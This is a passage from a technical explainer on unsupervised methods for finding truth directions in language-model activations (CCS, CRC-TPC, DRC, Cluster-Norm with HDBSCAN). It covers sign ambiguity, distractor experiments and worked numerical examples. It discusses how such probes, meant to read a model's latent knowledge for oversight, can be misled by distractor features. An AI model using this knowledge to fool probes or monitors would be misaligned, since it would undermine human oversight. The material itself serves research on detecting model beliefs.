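None of these methods determines which of its two groups contains the questions whose answer is "yes". For k-means, the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. For CRC-TPC, a direction and its opposite have the same variance. For CCS, reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the symmetric loss of Farquhar and colleagues is 0.02 for both pairs. The original loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because it is biased towards low probabilities, a bias unrelated to truth.

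This sign ambiguity is separate from the problem of finding the right feature, because someone would have to settle the sign of even a perfect truth probe. The loss doesn't single out truth, since neither of its terms refers to it, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any two-valued feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss.

Most researchers use labels to choose between the two possible assignments. Burns et al. and Wen et al. score both assignments on the test questions and report the higher accuracy. *OpenHalDet* instead uses labelled training examples to orient the score before testing. Reporting the higher accuracy means that no probe can score below 50%, and it gives even a useless probe a small advantage. With 400 test questions, a probe that guesses at random would average about 52%, and the average would be higher with fewer questions. Still, the labels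 only decide between two options, so a few reliable examples would be enough for an accurate probe.

Burns and colleagues also propose a way to determine the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Whales are fish" in different groups. If the probe separates true from false, exactly one of these statements is true. Whichever it is, the combined statement "Cats are mammals and whales are fish" must be false, so the group where the probe puts it is the false group. As a check, replacing "and" with "or" makes the combined statement true, so the probe should put it in the other group.

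Because a probe makes mistakes, one would want to repeat the test with many pairs of statements and follow the majority result. The proposal also requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements, and a probe fitted on simple statements to work on combined ones. Burns and colleagues describe it as possible in principle and do not use it in their evaluations. Even if it works, it only determines the direction's sign. A probe that tracked one person's beliefs could also pass the test if those beliefs were logically consistent.

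### Variants of the loss

Later versions of CCS mostly keep the contrast pairs and change how the objective balances confidence against consistency. Fry and colleagues suggest that CCS trades off two distances: the distance between the two scores in a pair, which should be large, and the distance of their midpoint from zero, which should be small. If the midpoint is far from zero, both scores fall on the same flat part of the sigmoid and give similar probabilities. For example, scores of 9 and 2 become 0.9999 and 0.88, while 3 and −3 become 0.95 and 0.05.

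Their midpoint-displacement loss drops the sigmoid and sets the balance directly, with weights of length 1:

loss = (λ − 1)·E[(X − Y)²] + λ·E[(X + Y)²]

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the loss depends only on the separation, and on normalised data the method is the same as CRC-TPC. At λ = 1, the loss depends only on the midpoint. In the invented example, direction A has a mean squared separation of 49 and a mean squared sum of 121, while direction B has 36 and 0. A has the lower loss when λ is below about 0.1, and B has the lower loss when λ is above that.

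When Fry and colleagues chose λ to imitate CCS, their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, not far below the 0.78 between separate CCS runs. When they chose λ for accuracy, average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. They used labels to find the best λ, so this gain is not available without labels.

Schouten and Bloem tested each of the two terms of CCS alone, using the symmetric confidence term. On five datasets where CCS worked well, accuracy was 81–100% with only the confidence term, but 60–70% with only the consistency term. They then prevented the consistency-only probe from outputting 0.5 for every text by fixing the length of the weights and excluding directions along which the training data did not vary. Accuracy hardly improved, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

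Their explanation is that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Those trained with consistency alone had almost no weight on the first few components. Consistency means little along a direction where the data barely vary, because every score is close to zero, so every pair of probabilities adds up to about 1.

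The probes of Schouten and Bloem, which succeed using confidence alone, cannot give every text a probability of 0 as in the earlier case. They have no constant b, so their scores average to zero after normalisation and cannot all be strongly negative.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should look for scores that are consistent relative to their overall size. They propose two objectives that can be written with the parts of the variance identity:

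- Difference-relative contrast (DRC) maximises the consistency part, −2E[XY], and ignores the confidence part.
- Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides the consistency part by the confidence part. The result is at most 1, which it reaches when the two scores in every pair are exact opposites.

Direction A scores −36 on DRC and about −0.42 on RRC, while B scores 18 and 1, so B is the better direction under both objectives. DRC is also the same as the midpoint-displacement loss with λ set to one half, because half the difference between E[(X + Y)²] and E[(X − Y)²] is 2E[XY]. Schouten and Bloem show that contrast-consistent reflection, an earlier method that penalizes pairs of activations that are not mirror images, also becomes DRC if the mismatch is measured by squared distance.

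Both objectives lead to eigenvalue problems, which standard software solves directly, without random starts or a learning rate. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is that direction's score on the objective. On datasets where CCS was reliable, DRC and RRC were almost exactly as accurate. Where CCS varied with its starting weights, their accuracy fell between that of its worst and best runs. They therefore improve on CCS mainly in stability, with little change in typical accuracy. At the full stop, where CRC-TPC failed on three datasets, DRC reached 93% to 99% on all three.

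VINC-S, which Belrose, Mallen and colleagues published in 2024 through the research group EleutherAI, also leads to an eigenvalue problem. According to Schouten and Bloem, it splits the objective of CRC-TPC into separate terms and adds others, including one that rewards similar scores for paraphrases of the same question and one that uses labels where they exist.

An eigenvalue problem returns a ranked list of directions instead of just one, which can help diagnose a failure. If the pairs differ in a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as Schouten and Bloem found for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were closer in size on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. On COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The first direction had an accuracy of only 53%. Schouten and Bloem read the examples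 with the most extreme scores and found that this direction seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction reached 70%, slightly above the 68% of the best CCS run. One can tell from the eigenvalues, without labels, that the COPA pairs differ in more than one way, but finding out that the second direction is more accurate requires labels.

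## How a probe settles on the wrong feature

The leading direction on COPA is an example of a common failure, in which an unsupervised probe divides the questions neatly by the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss allows this failure, and they produced it on purpose by adding distractors to prompts. A distractor is a prominent feature other than the one researchers want the probe to find.

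### Any split of the questions can satisfy the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues states that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers "yes" to exactly those questions for which h is 1. To prove it, take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, and put these values into the two terms of the loss:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0

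confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The averaged prediction, ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)), equals h.

For example, two of the four questions used earlier are about animals. If h is 1 for those two and 0 for the others, the probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Are whales fish?", and "no" to "Is Paris in France?" and "Is 2 + 2 = 5?". Two of these answers are wrong, but the loss is zero.

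A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach the one in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 covers probes with any outputs. It states that any probe can be turned into another that has exactly the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers. Wherever the original answer differs from the chosen one, the conversion replaces both probabilities in the pair with one minus their value, which leaves the symmetric version of the loss unchanged. The sign ambiguity involves the same reversal, but applied to every question at once rather than to any selection of them.

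Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to produce the required outputs, and even if one can, training may not find it. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the outcome depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and nobody has a sound argument that these favour truth.

A linear probe on GPT-J has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries in an activation, but 600 training pairs provide only 1,200 activations. With more weights than activations, the probe can usually fit any rule that splits the training questions evenly, even a random one. Restricting probes to linear ones therefore rules out little on the training data. The restriction matters more on new questions, where a probe can keep following the rule only if the activations contain something that corresponds to it.

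### Many probes with similar accuracy

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many good linear probes CCS could find in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using datasets where a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy. After fitting one CCS probe, Roger fitted a second with weights at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. When Roger trained the probes on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

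Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it could be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. In a comment on the post, one of CCS's developers disagreed with the second point. The 20 probes might all divide the texts in nearly the same way, and then it would matter little which one CCS found.

For example, suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify every text correctly, even though their weights are at right angles. After removing the first entry, the second can still be used to classify every text. But removing the direction (1, 1), which joins the averages of the two groups, moves both groups to (0, 0), so no probe can separate them.

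Roger found the same pattern in real activations. Removing the direction between the average true text and the average false text reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50% accuracy. This fits the developer's view that there is only one truth-like feature, but Roger did not report how often the 20 probes gave the same answers.

Roger also found that a low training loss was a poor predictor of the loss on new questions. On test questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. The probes often confidently classified both members of a pair as true, or both as false. Accuracy stayed high because the correct member usually got the higher score. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones, which suggests that the probes were not merely memorising each dataset.

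### Three experiments with distractors

Roger's probes all had high accuracy, so they are not examples of CCS choosing a feature unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested for this in the models Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They took activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 and from the encoder output of the T5 models.

In each experiment, they compared an ordinary prompt with one containing a distractor. They ran every method with 50 random seeds, and in the first two experiments they measured accuracy against both the correct answers and the distractor. Their floor was a probe with random weights, and their ceiling was a logistic regression trained with labels. They scored the logistic regression on its own training data, which makes the ceiling somewhat too high. Still, it worked well in all the experiments, which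 suggests that the activations contained the correct answer even when the unsupervised methods missed it.

The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Each review appeared in a pair of prompts, one ending in "the sentiment of this example is positive" and the other in "the sentiment of this example is negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and the word "Banana" to a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" to the other half, so both prompts in a pair contained the same word. Since the word had nothing to do with the sentiment, a probe that detected the word perfectly would be right about the sentiment only half the time.

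On Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, all three unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the added word with high accuracy instead. The CCS results had two peaks, and a substantial number of the 50 probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy. These probes differed from the rest only in their starting weights. An average would hide such a split. If half the probes scored 100% and half scored 50%, the mean would be 75%, far from any probe's score.

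The results on other datasets and models were more mixed. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied most with the correct choice and second most with the added word. CRC-TPC and k-means therefore did well on the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. T5-11B behaved roughly like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although some of its CCS probes still found it. The DBpedia result suggests that probes find the added word when it is the most prominent feature.

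The second experiment used a more natural distractor, a stated opinion, because real datasets rarely have "Banana" at the end of every other review. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

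On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS results did not have two peaks this time. The effect appeared at every layer Farquhar and colleagues examined. One statement of her opinion was also enough to produce it in T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, so the main test on that model used five.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether two words match, rather than what Alice believes. If Alice says "positive", her word matches the last word of the positive member and differs from the last word of the negative one. If she says "negative", the reverse is true. A probe for matching words would give exactly the same answers as a probe for her opinion, so the experiment does not show which one was found.

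In the third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's answer to the final question but did not state it. The task was to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options. Three solved examples showed Alice answering correctly, except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who always answered questions about companies incorrectly. Half of the final questions were about companies, and the other half covered the remaining 13 topics.

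A probe that followed Alice would be right on the other topics and wrong on companies, so Farquhar and colleagues reported the two groups separately. They used only the other topics to decide which side of the probe meant "choice 1", because otherwise reversing the answers could have turned a probe that was always wrong about companies into one that was always right.

On Chinchilla, the CCS results for companies again had two peaks. Almost half of the 50 probes gave Alice's answer instead of the correct one, while accuracy on the other topics stayed fairly high. CRC-TPC and k-means still did well on companies, even though a plot of the activations showed clusters for both the correct choice and the company topic.

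This result is less general than the first two. With T5-FLAN-XXL, CCS was accurate on all topics with both prompts. With T5-11B, it was only about 60% accurate on the other topics even with the ordinary prompt, apparently because it mostly detected whether the text was about a company. Later attempts to reproduce the experiments on smaller models also found weaker effects.

It is also debatable whether following Alice counts as an error here. The final text reads 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Given the examples, the version with the wrong topic more accurately describes what Alice says. A probe that tracked the truth of the whole sentence, rather than the correct answer to the question, could therefore also follow Alice.

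Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who developed these experiments, were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with strategies for making AI systems act as people intend. They were 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They gave these estimates in *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), a forum post about the paper.

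### Why the distractor does not cancel

The result with "Banana" and "Shed" is puzzling because both members of a pair contain the same word, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove its effect. CCS should not select this feature either, because a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both members the same confident probability, which the consistency term penalises. Sam Marks, who also studies truth in language models, raised this objection in the comments on the forum post.

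One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer word. One such combination is the exclusive-or (XOR) of "the text ends in Banana" and "the answer is negative", which is true when exactly one of the two is true. For a Banana review, it is true of the positive member and false of the negative one. For a Shed review, the reverse holds. The two members always have opposite values, so a probe for this combination has a low CCS loss. This is the probe in Theorem 1, with h equal to 1 for Banana reviews.

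Laurito and colleagues work out what this does to the activations. They suppose that the model represents the combination along a direction of its own. The table shows invented activations with four entries, which stand for the following features:

- The answer word: 3 for "positive" and −3 for "negative".
- The added word: 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed".
- The combination: 2 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −2 otherwise.
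- Truth: 1 if the text gives the review's real sentiment, and −1 otherwise.

| Review and added word | Activation with "positive" | Activation with "negative" | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, Banana | (3, 3, 2, 1) | (−3, 3, −2, −1) | (6, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| Unfavourable, Banana | (3, 3, 2, −1) | (−3, 3, −2, 1) | (6, 0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 4, −2) |
| Favourable, Shed | (3, −3, −2, 1) | (−3, −3, 2, −1) | (6, 0, −4, 2) | (0, 0, −4, 2) |
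| Unfavourable, Shed | (3, −3, −2, −1) | (−3, −3, 2, 1) | (6, 0, −4, −2) | (0, 0, −4, −2) |

Normalisation removes the first entry, and the second, for the added word itself, cancels as expected. The third entry remains. Its variance is 16, while the variance of the entry for truth is 4, so CRC-TPC would separate Banana from Shed.

CCS could bring its loss close to zero using either the third or the fourth entry. But a weight of 1 on the third entry alone gives a loss of about 0.014, compared with 0.072 for the same weight on the fourth. Training therefore tends somewhat to favour the more prominent feature, though a probe whose starting weights favour truth may still settle on truth. This may be why CCS found different features on DBpedia when it started from different weights.

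The argument extends beyond exclusive-or. Let Δ₁ be the change in value along the combination's direction when "negative" is replaced with "positive" in a text containing "Banana", and let Δ₂ be the same change for a text containing "Shed". If the two words are equally common, normalisation subtracts the average of Δ₁ and Δ₂. This leaves ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂) in the Banana pairs and −½(Δ₁ − Δ₂) in the Shed pairs, so the distractor remains whenever Δ₁ and Δ₂ differ. In the table, Δ₁ is 4 and Δ₂ is −4, which leaves 4 and −4. If the model instead represented only "positive and Banana", with 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, Δ₁ would be 1 and Δ₂ would be 0, which leaves ½ and −½.

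Removing every combination that involves the answer word would not solve this, because it would also remove truth. "The sentiment is positive" is true when the review and the answer word match. The author who replied to Marks made this point, and did not see how further normalisation could remove the distractor without also breaking the intended use of CCS. Huben (2022) had already warned in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* that normalisation might not be enough to ensure truth-like features.

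### How firm is the evidence for exclusive-or features?

This explanation requires models to represent combinations that seem to have no use. In the replies to *Discussion*, the author said that unpublished plots of the activations supported it, but that the idea that such combinations are common was speculative. Marks expected the idea to be wrong but found that it held in every case tested (*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, 2024).

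Marks used statements about which country a city is in. Half contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" while the others began with "Bob:". On Llama 2 13B, linear probes trained with labels could read the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with nearly perfect accuracy, although there is no obvious reason for a model to compute it. They could still do so after Marks subtracted separate means from the statements with and without "not", much as whole-dataset normalisation does for the two answer words. Tests on texts ending in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave similar results.

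A control experiment suggests that these combinations come from what the model learned in training. Marks shuffled the model's weights and fitted the probes again. The probes could still detect the individual words, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or did not exceed 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% without any representation of the exclusive-or, by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present. That test is wrong in only one of the four possible cases, when both are present.

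The comments on Marks's post give some reasons for caution. The first experiments used only 1,500 statements with "not" and 1,500 without, while each activation had 5,120 entries. The training and test statements were also not fully independent, and some probes scored below 50% as a result. Marks therefore repeated the test with 10,000 inputs. Another researcher tried to reproduce the finding on a different model with Amazon reviews and got over 90% on each separate feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, a result the researcher called preliminary.

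It is also unclear why models would represent these combinations. One commenter suggested that they are a side effect of computing many features at once. If a model computes "Alice" slightly differently whenever "not" is present, a probe can detect the combination from that difference. If Laurito and colleagues are right, such a side effect would be enough for a probe to pick up a distractor.

In Marks's data, the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice" was much less prominent than either word. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while the exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. With contrast pairs, however, subtraction removes the distractor and normalisation removes the answer word, so a fairly weak combination of the two can be the most prominent feature left.

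Marks's results make the explanation plausible, especially because one of the tests used the same two words as Farquhar and colleagues. But they do not show directly that the CCS probes on Chinchilla used the exclusive-or direction, because a labelled probe can find a feature that an unsupervised probe would never select.

### Distractors in more ordinary data

A researcher who adds "Banana" to the prompts knows what to look for, but in real use the distractor may be a pattern that nobody has noticed. *Discussion* gives the example of a dataset in which some questions begin with "What" and the others with "Why".

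More recent tests used less artificial distractors. In work summarized in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues added differences in punctuation, verb tense or flattery of the user's opinion to mathematics problems. These differences were unrelated to whether the solution was correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell most when the added feature was very prominent.

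Other tests used datasets that already contained two features one might want to predict. Political leaning was the most prominent feature in LIAR, a set of political claims, and toxicity was the most prominent in Civil Comments, a set of online comments. Most methods did well when the prompt clearly asked for the prominent feature and badly when it clearly asked for the other one. Combining several principal components avoided the problem on LIAR but not on Civil Comments.

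In two other tests, the distractor was a by-product of how the data were put together. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, some unsupervised methods learned to tell the two kinds of text apart instead of judging the solutions. Canavan and colleagues also found that unsupervised methods did poorly on the sequences of computer commands, even when half the training examples were malicious. They attribute this to prominent features such as the length of the answer.

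## Normalising within clusters, step by step

Whole-dataset normalisation does not remove a distractor whose effect differs from one pair to the next. Cluster-Norm uses a clustering algorithm to group similar pairs, then normalises each group using its own means, much as Burns and colleagues normalised each prompt template separately.

### The procedure

Laurito and colleagues begin with ordinary contrast pairs and record the activation at the last token of each text. In Mistral-7B, their main model, they use layer 24, three quarters of the way through, because in preliminary experiments their probes were more accurate at between 50% and 90% of the depth. They then take four steps:

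1. Average the two activations of each pair: mᵢ = ½(φᵢ⁺ + φᵢ⁻).
2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages, which assigns each pair i to a cluster j.
3. Normalise the positive and the negative members separately within each cluster: φ̃ᵢ⁺ = (φᵢ⁺ − μⱼ⁺) / σⱼ⁺ and φ̃ᵢ⁻ = (φᵢ⁻ − μⱼ⁻) / σⱼ⁻.
4. Fit CCS or CRC-TPC to the normalised activations from all the clusters together.

Here μⱼ⁺ and σⱼ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive members in cluster j, and μⱼ⁻ and σⱼ⁻ are the same quantities for the negative members. The pair averages only determine which cluster each pair belongs to, and the probe never uses them. There is one probe for the whole dataset, not one per cluster. With a single cluster, the procedure is the same as whole-dataset normalisation.

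Laurito and colleagues do not specify whether σ is a single number for each cluster or a separate number for each entry of the activation. The choice matters when reproducing the method, because a separate σ may be zero for some entries if a distractor has exactly the same effect on every pair in a cluster, and dividing by zero is impossible. The examples below only subtract the means, as Canavan and colleagues do in whole-dataset normalisation.

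### A worked example

Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". The table shows invented differences between the positive and negative members of four pairs. The first entry of each difference depends on the added word and the second on truth. Subtracting μⱼ⁺ from the positive member and μⱼ⁻ from the negative member reduces their difference by μⱼ⁺ − μⱼ⁻, the average difference in the cluster, so the whole calculation needs only the differences.

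| Added word | Correct answer | Difference before | After whole-dataset centring | After centring within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | (13, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Banana | Negative | (13, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Shed | Positive | (7, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shed | Negative | (7, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The average difference over all four pairs is (10, 0). Subtracting it removes the part of the first entry that comes from the answer word alone, but leaves 3 for Banana and −3 for Shed. The variance is then 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, so CRC-TPC separates Banana from Shed and gets half the answers wrong.

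If the clusters match the two words, the average difference is (13, 0) in one cluster and (7, 0) in the other. Subtracting each cluster's average leaves zero in the first entry of every pair's difference. Only the second entry still varies, and CRC-TPC classifies all four pairs correctly.

Laurito and colleagues note that Cluster-Norm removes combinations of the distractor with the answer word, but not combinations of the distractor with truth. Suppose the model also represents the exclusive-or of "the text is true" and "the text ends in Banana". Among the Banana pairs, the difference along this direction might be −2 when the positive member is true and 2 when it is false, with the signs reversed among the Shed pairs. The average in each cluster is already zero, so centring changes nothing. The variance is 4, compared with 1 for truth, so CRC-TPC would select this direction. It would then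 classify every pair with one word correctly and every pair with the other incorrectly. This could happen only if the model represented the combination more strongly than truth.

### Why cluster the averages

Laurito and colleagues cluster each pair's average so that the algorithm does not group the pairs by their correct answers. If it did, centring each cluster would remove the information about which answer is correct.

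The invented activations used earlier to explain the exclusive-or account show how this works. Their four entries stand for the answer word, the added word, the combination of the two, and truth. A favourable review with "Banana" has the activations (3, 3, 2, 1) and (−3, 3, −2, −1), which average to (0, 3, 0, 0). An unfavourable review with "Banana" has the same average, and both reviews with "Shed" average to (0, −3, 0, 0). Averaging cancels everything that differs between the members of a pair but keeps the added word, which both members contain, so the averages form one cluster for each added word.

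The values for true and false texts don't have to be exact opposites. Each pair has one true text and one false text, so if true texts had the value 5 along some direction and false texts had 1, every pair would average 3. Because this average is the same for every pair, it doesn't affect the clusters.

Clustering the differences between paired activations instead would be risky because those differences contain information about truth. Clustering the individual activations could group them by answer word, which could put the two members of a pair in different clusters.

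Schouten and Bloem reach a similar result in their analysis of CCS. In the ideal case, the two members of a pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the probe's boundary, so their sum has no component at right angles to that boundary. Schouten and Bloem call the table of these sums the commonality matrix because it captures the features the members of each pair share. The sum is twice the average, so the same argument applies to Cluster-Norm. Schouten and Bloem first centre the activations over the whole dataset, but this moves every average by the same amount and doesn't change the distances between them.

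Cluster-Norm therefore assumes that the averages carry no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a potential limitation, and say it seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

One reason to doubt this is that the two texts in a pair have the same correct answer, even though only one of them is true. Both texts contain the same review, and the correct answer is "positive" whenever that review is favourable. If the model represents the review as favourable at the last token of both texts, this information stays in the average. The same could happen with "Are cats mammals?" if the model computes the answer before it reaches "Yes" or "No".

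Adding a fifth entry to the invented activations shows the effect. The entry is 4 in both members of a pair for a favourable review and −4 in both for an unfavourable one. The averages then vary by ±3 in the entry for the added word and by ±4 in the new entry, so k-means with two clusters would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and centring would remove truth completely. Four clusters wouldn't help, because each would contain one word and one kind of review, so all its pairs would still have the same correct answer.

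### How HDBSCAN forms clusters

Laurito and colleagues cluster the averages with HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), an algorithm Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed to find dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, which is the advantage Laurito and colleagues mention. They use a minimum cluster size of 5 and straight-line distance, both defaults in scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN*, the implementation they used.

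The documentation of hdbscan, a separate Python library for the same algorithm, describes the steps. Suppose eleven pair averages lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, at 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and at 60.

HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each point is by computing its core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The min_samples setting determines k, which defaults to the minimum cluster size. Scikit-learn counts the point itself as one of the k, so with min_samples set to 5, the core distance is the distance to the fourth-nearest other point. This is 2 for the point at 2, 4 for the point at 0, and 39 for the point at 60.

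The algorithm then replaces the distance d(a, b) between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

d′(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

The points at 0 and 1 are now 4 apart instead of 1, and the points at 24 and 60 are 39 apart instead of 36. The distance between 4 and 20 is still 16. Moving isolated points further away makes them less likely to connect two clusters.

The next step is to link every pair of points, then remove the links from longest to shortest. (In practice, HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, so it has far fewer links to examine.) Removing the links of length 39 isolates the point at 60. Removing the link of length 16 separates the other ten points into two groups of five. Removing the links of length 4 breaks up both groups.

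A separation counts as a split into new clusters only if both parts have at least five points, the minimum cluster size. The point at 60 separates alone, so HDBSCAN treats it as having dropped out of the original cluster. The separation at 16 produces two new clusters. The one at 4 produces none because every piece has fewer than five points.

Finally, HDBSCAN chooses between large clusters and the smaller ones inside them. For each point in a cluster, it takes 1 divided by the distance at which the point leaves and subtracts 1 divided by the distance at which the cluster formed. The sum of these differences is the cluster's stability score. Each group of five scores 5 × (1/4 − 1/16), or about 0.94, for a total of about 1.88. The original cluster of all eleven points scores about 0.65, so HDBSCAN keeps the two smaller ones. The point at 60 belongs to neither and gets the label −1, which means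 noise.

If the minimum cluster size were six, eleven points could not form two clusters. Scikit-learn does not return a single cluster by default, so it would label all eleven points as noise.

### Pairs that belong to no cluster

Step 3 of Cluster-Norm needs a cluster for every pair, but HDBSCAN may leave many pairs without one, labelling them −1. Laurito and colleagues do not explain what happens to these pairs. One could leave them out of the training data, put each in the nearest cluster, or treat them all as one more cluster. A program that loops over the labels and normalises each group would do the last.

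Treating the noise as a cluster can reintroduce variance from the distractor. In the worked example, suppose a share s of the pairs are noise, with equal numbers of Banana and Shed, and the other pairs are in the right clusters. Centring the noise pairs together leaves 3 or −3 in their first entry, so the variance along that entry over the whole dataset is 9s, while the variance along truth is still 1. CRC-TPC would therefore find the added word again once more than one ninth of the pairs, about 11%, were noise.

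There could easily be that much noise. According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the algorithm can do well with up to about 50 or 100 dimensions, but its performance can drop a lot beyond that. Activations in models like Mistral-7B have thousands of dimensions, and Laurito and colleagues do not mention reducing this number before clustering. One could reduce it by projecting the averages onto their first 50 principal components.

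Lowering min_samples also reduces the number of points that hdbscan labels as noise. Larger values are more conservative and restrict clusters to denser areas. By default, min_samples equals the minimum cluster size, so raising that minimum to avoid tiny clusters also changes which points count as noise, unless min_samples is set separately.

If nearly all the pairs were noise and formed one group, Cluster-Norm would reduce to whole-dataset normalisation. When the method makes no difference, it therefore helps to check how many clusters HDBSCAN found and how many pairs it left out.

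### When truth disappears with the distractor

The worked example assumes that half the pairs in each cluster have a true positive member, meaning that the correct answer is "positive". Let q be the share of such pairs in a cluster. Before centring, the truth entry of the difference is 1 for these pairs and −1 for the others, so its mean is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Every value squared is 1, so the variance that remains after centring is:

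1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

| Share q with a true positive member | Truth entry when the positive member is true | Truth entry when the negative member is true | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | no such pairs | 0 |

Moderate imbalance removes little of the truth variance, since a cluster with 70% of one answer keeps 84% of it. The loss is serious when the distractor is strongly correlated with truth. Suppose the correct answer is "positive" for 90% of the Banana pairs and 10% of the Shed pairs. Clustering by word still removes the variance due to the word, but it also removes 64% of the truth variance. Another feature with a variance of 0.5, such as review length, would now be stronger than truth instead of weaker, so CRC-TPC would select it.

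If nothing else varied, CRC-TPC would still answer every question correctly, because the truth entries keep the right sign. But most of them are now only 0.2 from zero, so a little random variation would produce mistakes.

With whole-dataset normalisation, the same data would give a probe that mostly followed the added word. The probe would be right 90% of the time, and might look successful until someone used it on texts where the word no longer matched the answer. When the word and the answer match perfectly, whole-dataset normalisation gives 100% accuracy on such data, while Cluster-Norm removes both features. CRC-TPC would still return a direction, because any data that varies has a top component, but that direction would be unrelated to truth.

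The dataset as a whole can also be imbalanced. In one of Canavan and colleagues' training sets, 99% of the command sequences are safe, so centring over the whole dataset would leave only about 4% of the truth variance of a balanced set. Clustering cannot recover the lost variance, because centring within clusters leaves at most as much truth variance as centring over the whole dataset, and less whenever q differs between clusters.

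One can estimate q for each large cluster before using the method, using a few questions with known answers. These estimates would also show whether the averages carry information about the correct answer, since clusters based on that information would have q near 0 or 1.

### Choosing the clusters

The same formula shows how closely the clusters have to match the distractor. If a share r of a cluster's pairs contain "Banana", centring leaves 4r(1 − r) of the word's variance. If that variance was originally 9, the word remains more prominent than truth until r is above about 0.97 in one cluster and below about 0.03 in the other. At 90% accuracy, which would be good for many clustering tasks, the word still has a variance of 3.24. A weaker distractor would allow more clustering mistakes. A good cluster therefore has r close to 0 or 1 and q close to one half.

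HDBSCAN finds groups that are dense and well separated in the averages, and these may reflect topic instead of the distractor. If it put comedies in one cluster and horror films in another, with both words equally common in each, centring would leave the word's variance at 9. The most prominent feature of the averages may not be the one that causes problems in the differences. For example, genre might change the averages a lot but hardly interact with the answer word, while a small punctuation detail interacted strongly with the word and barely changed the averages.

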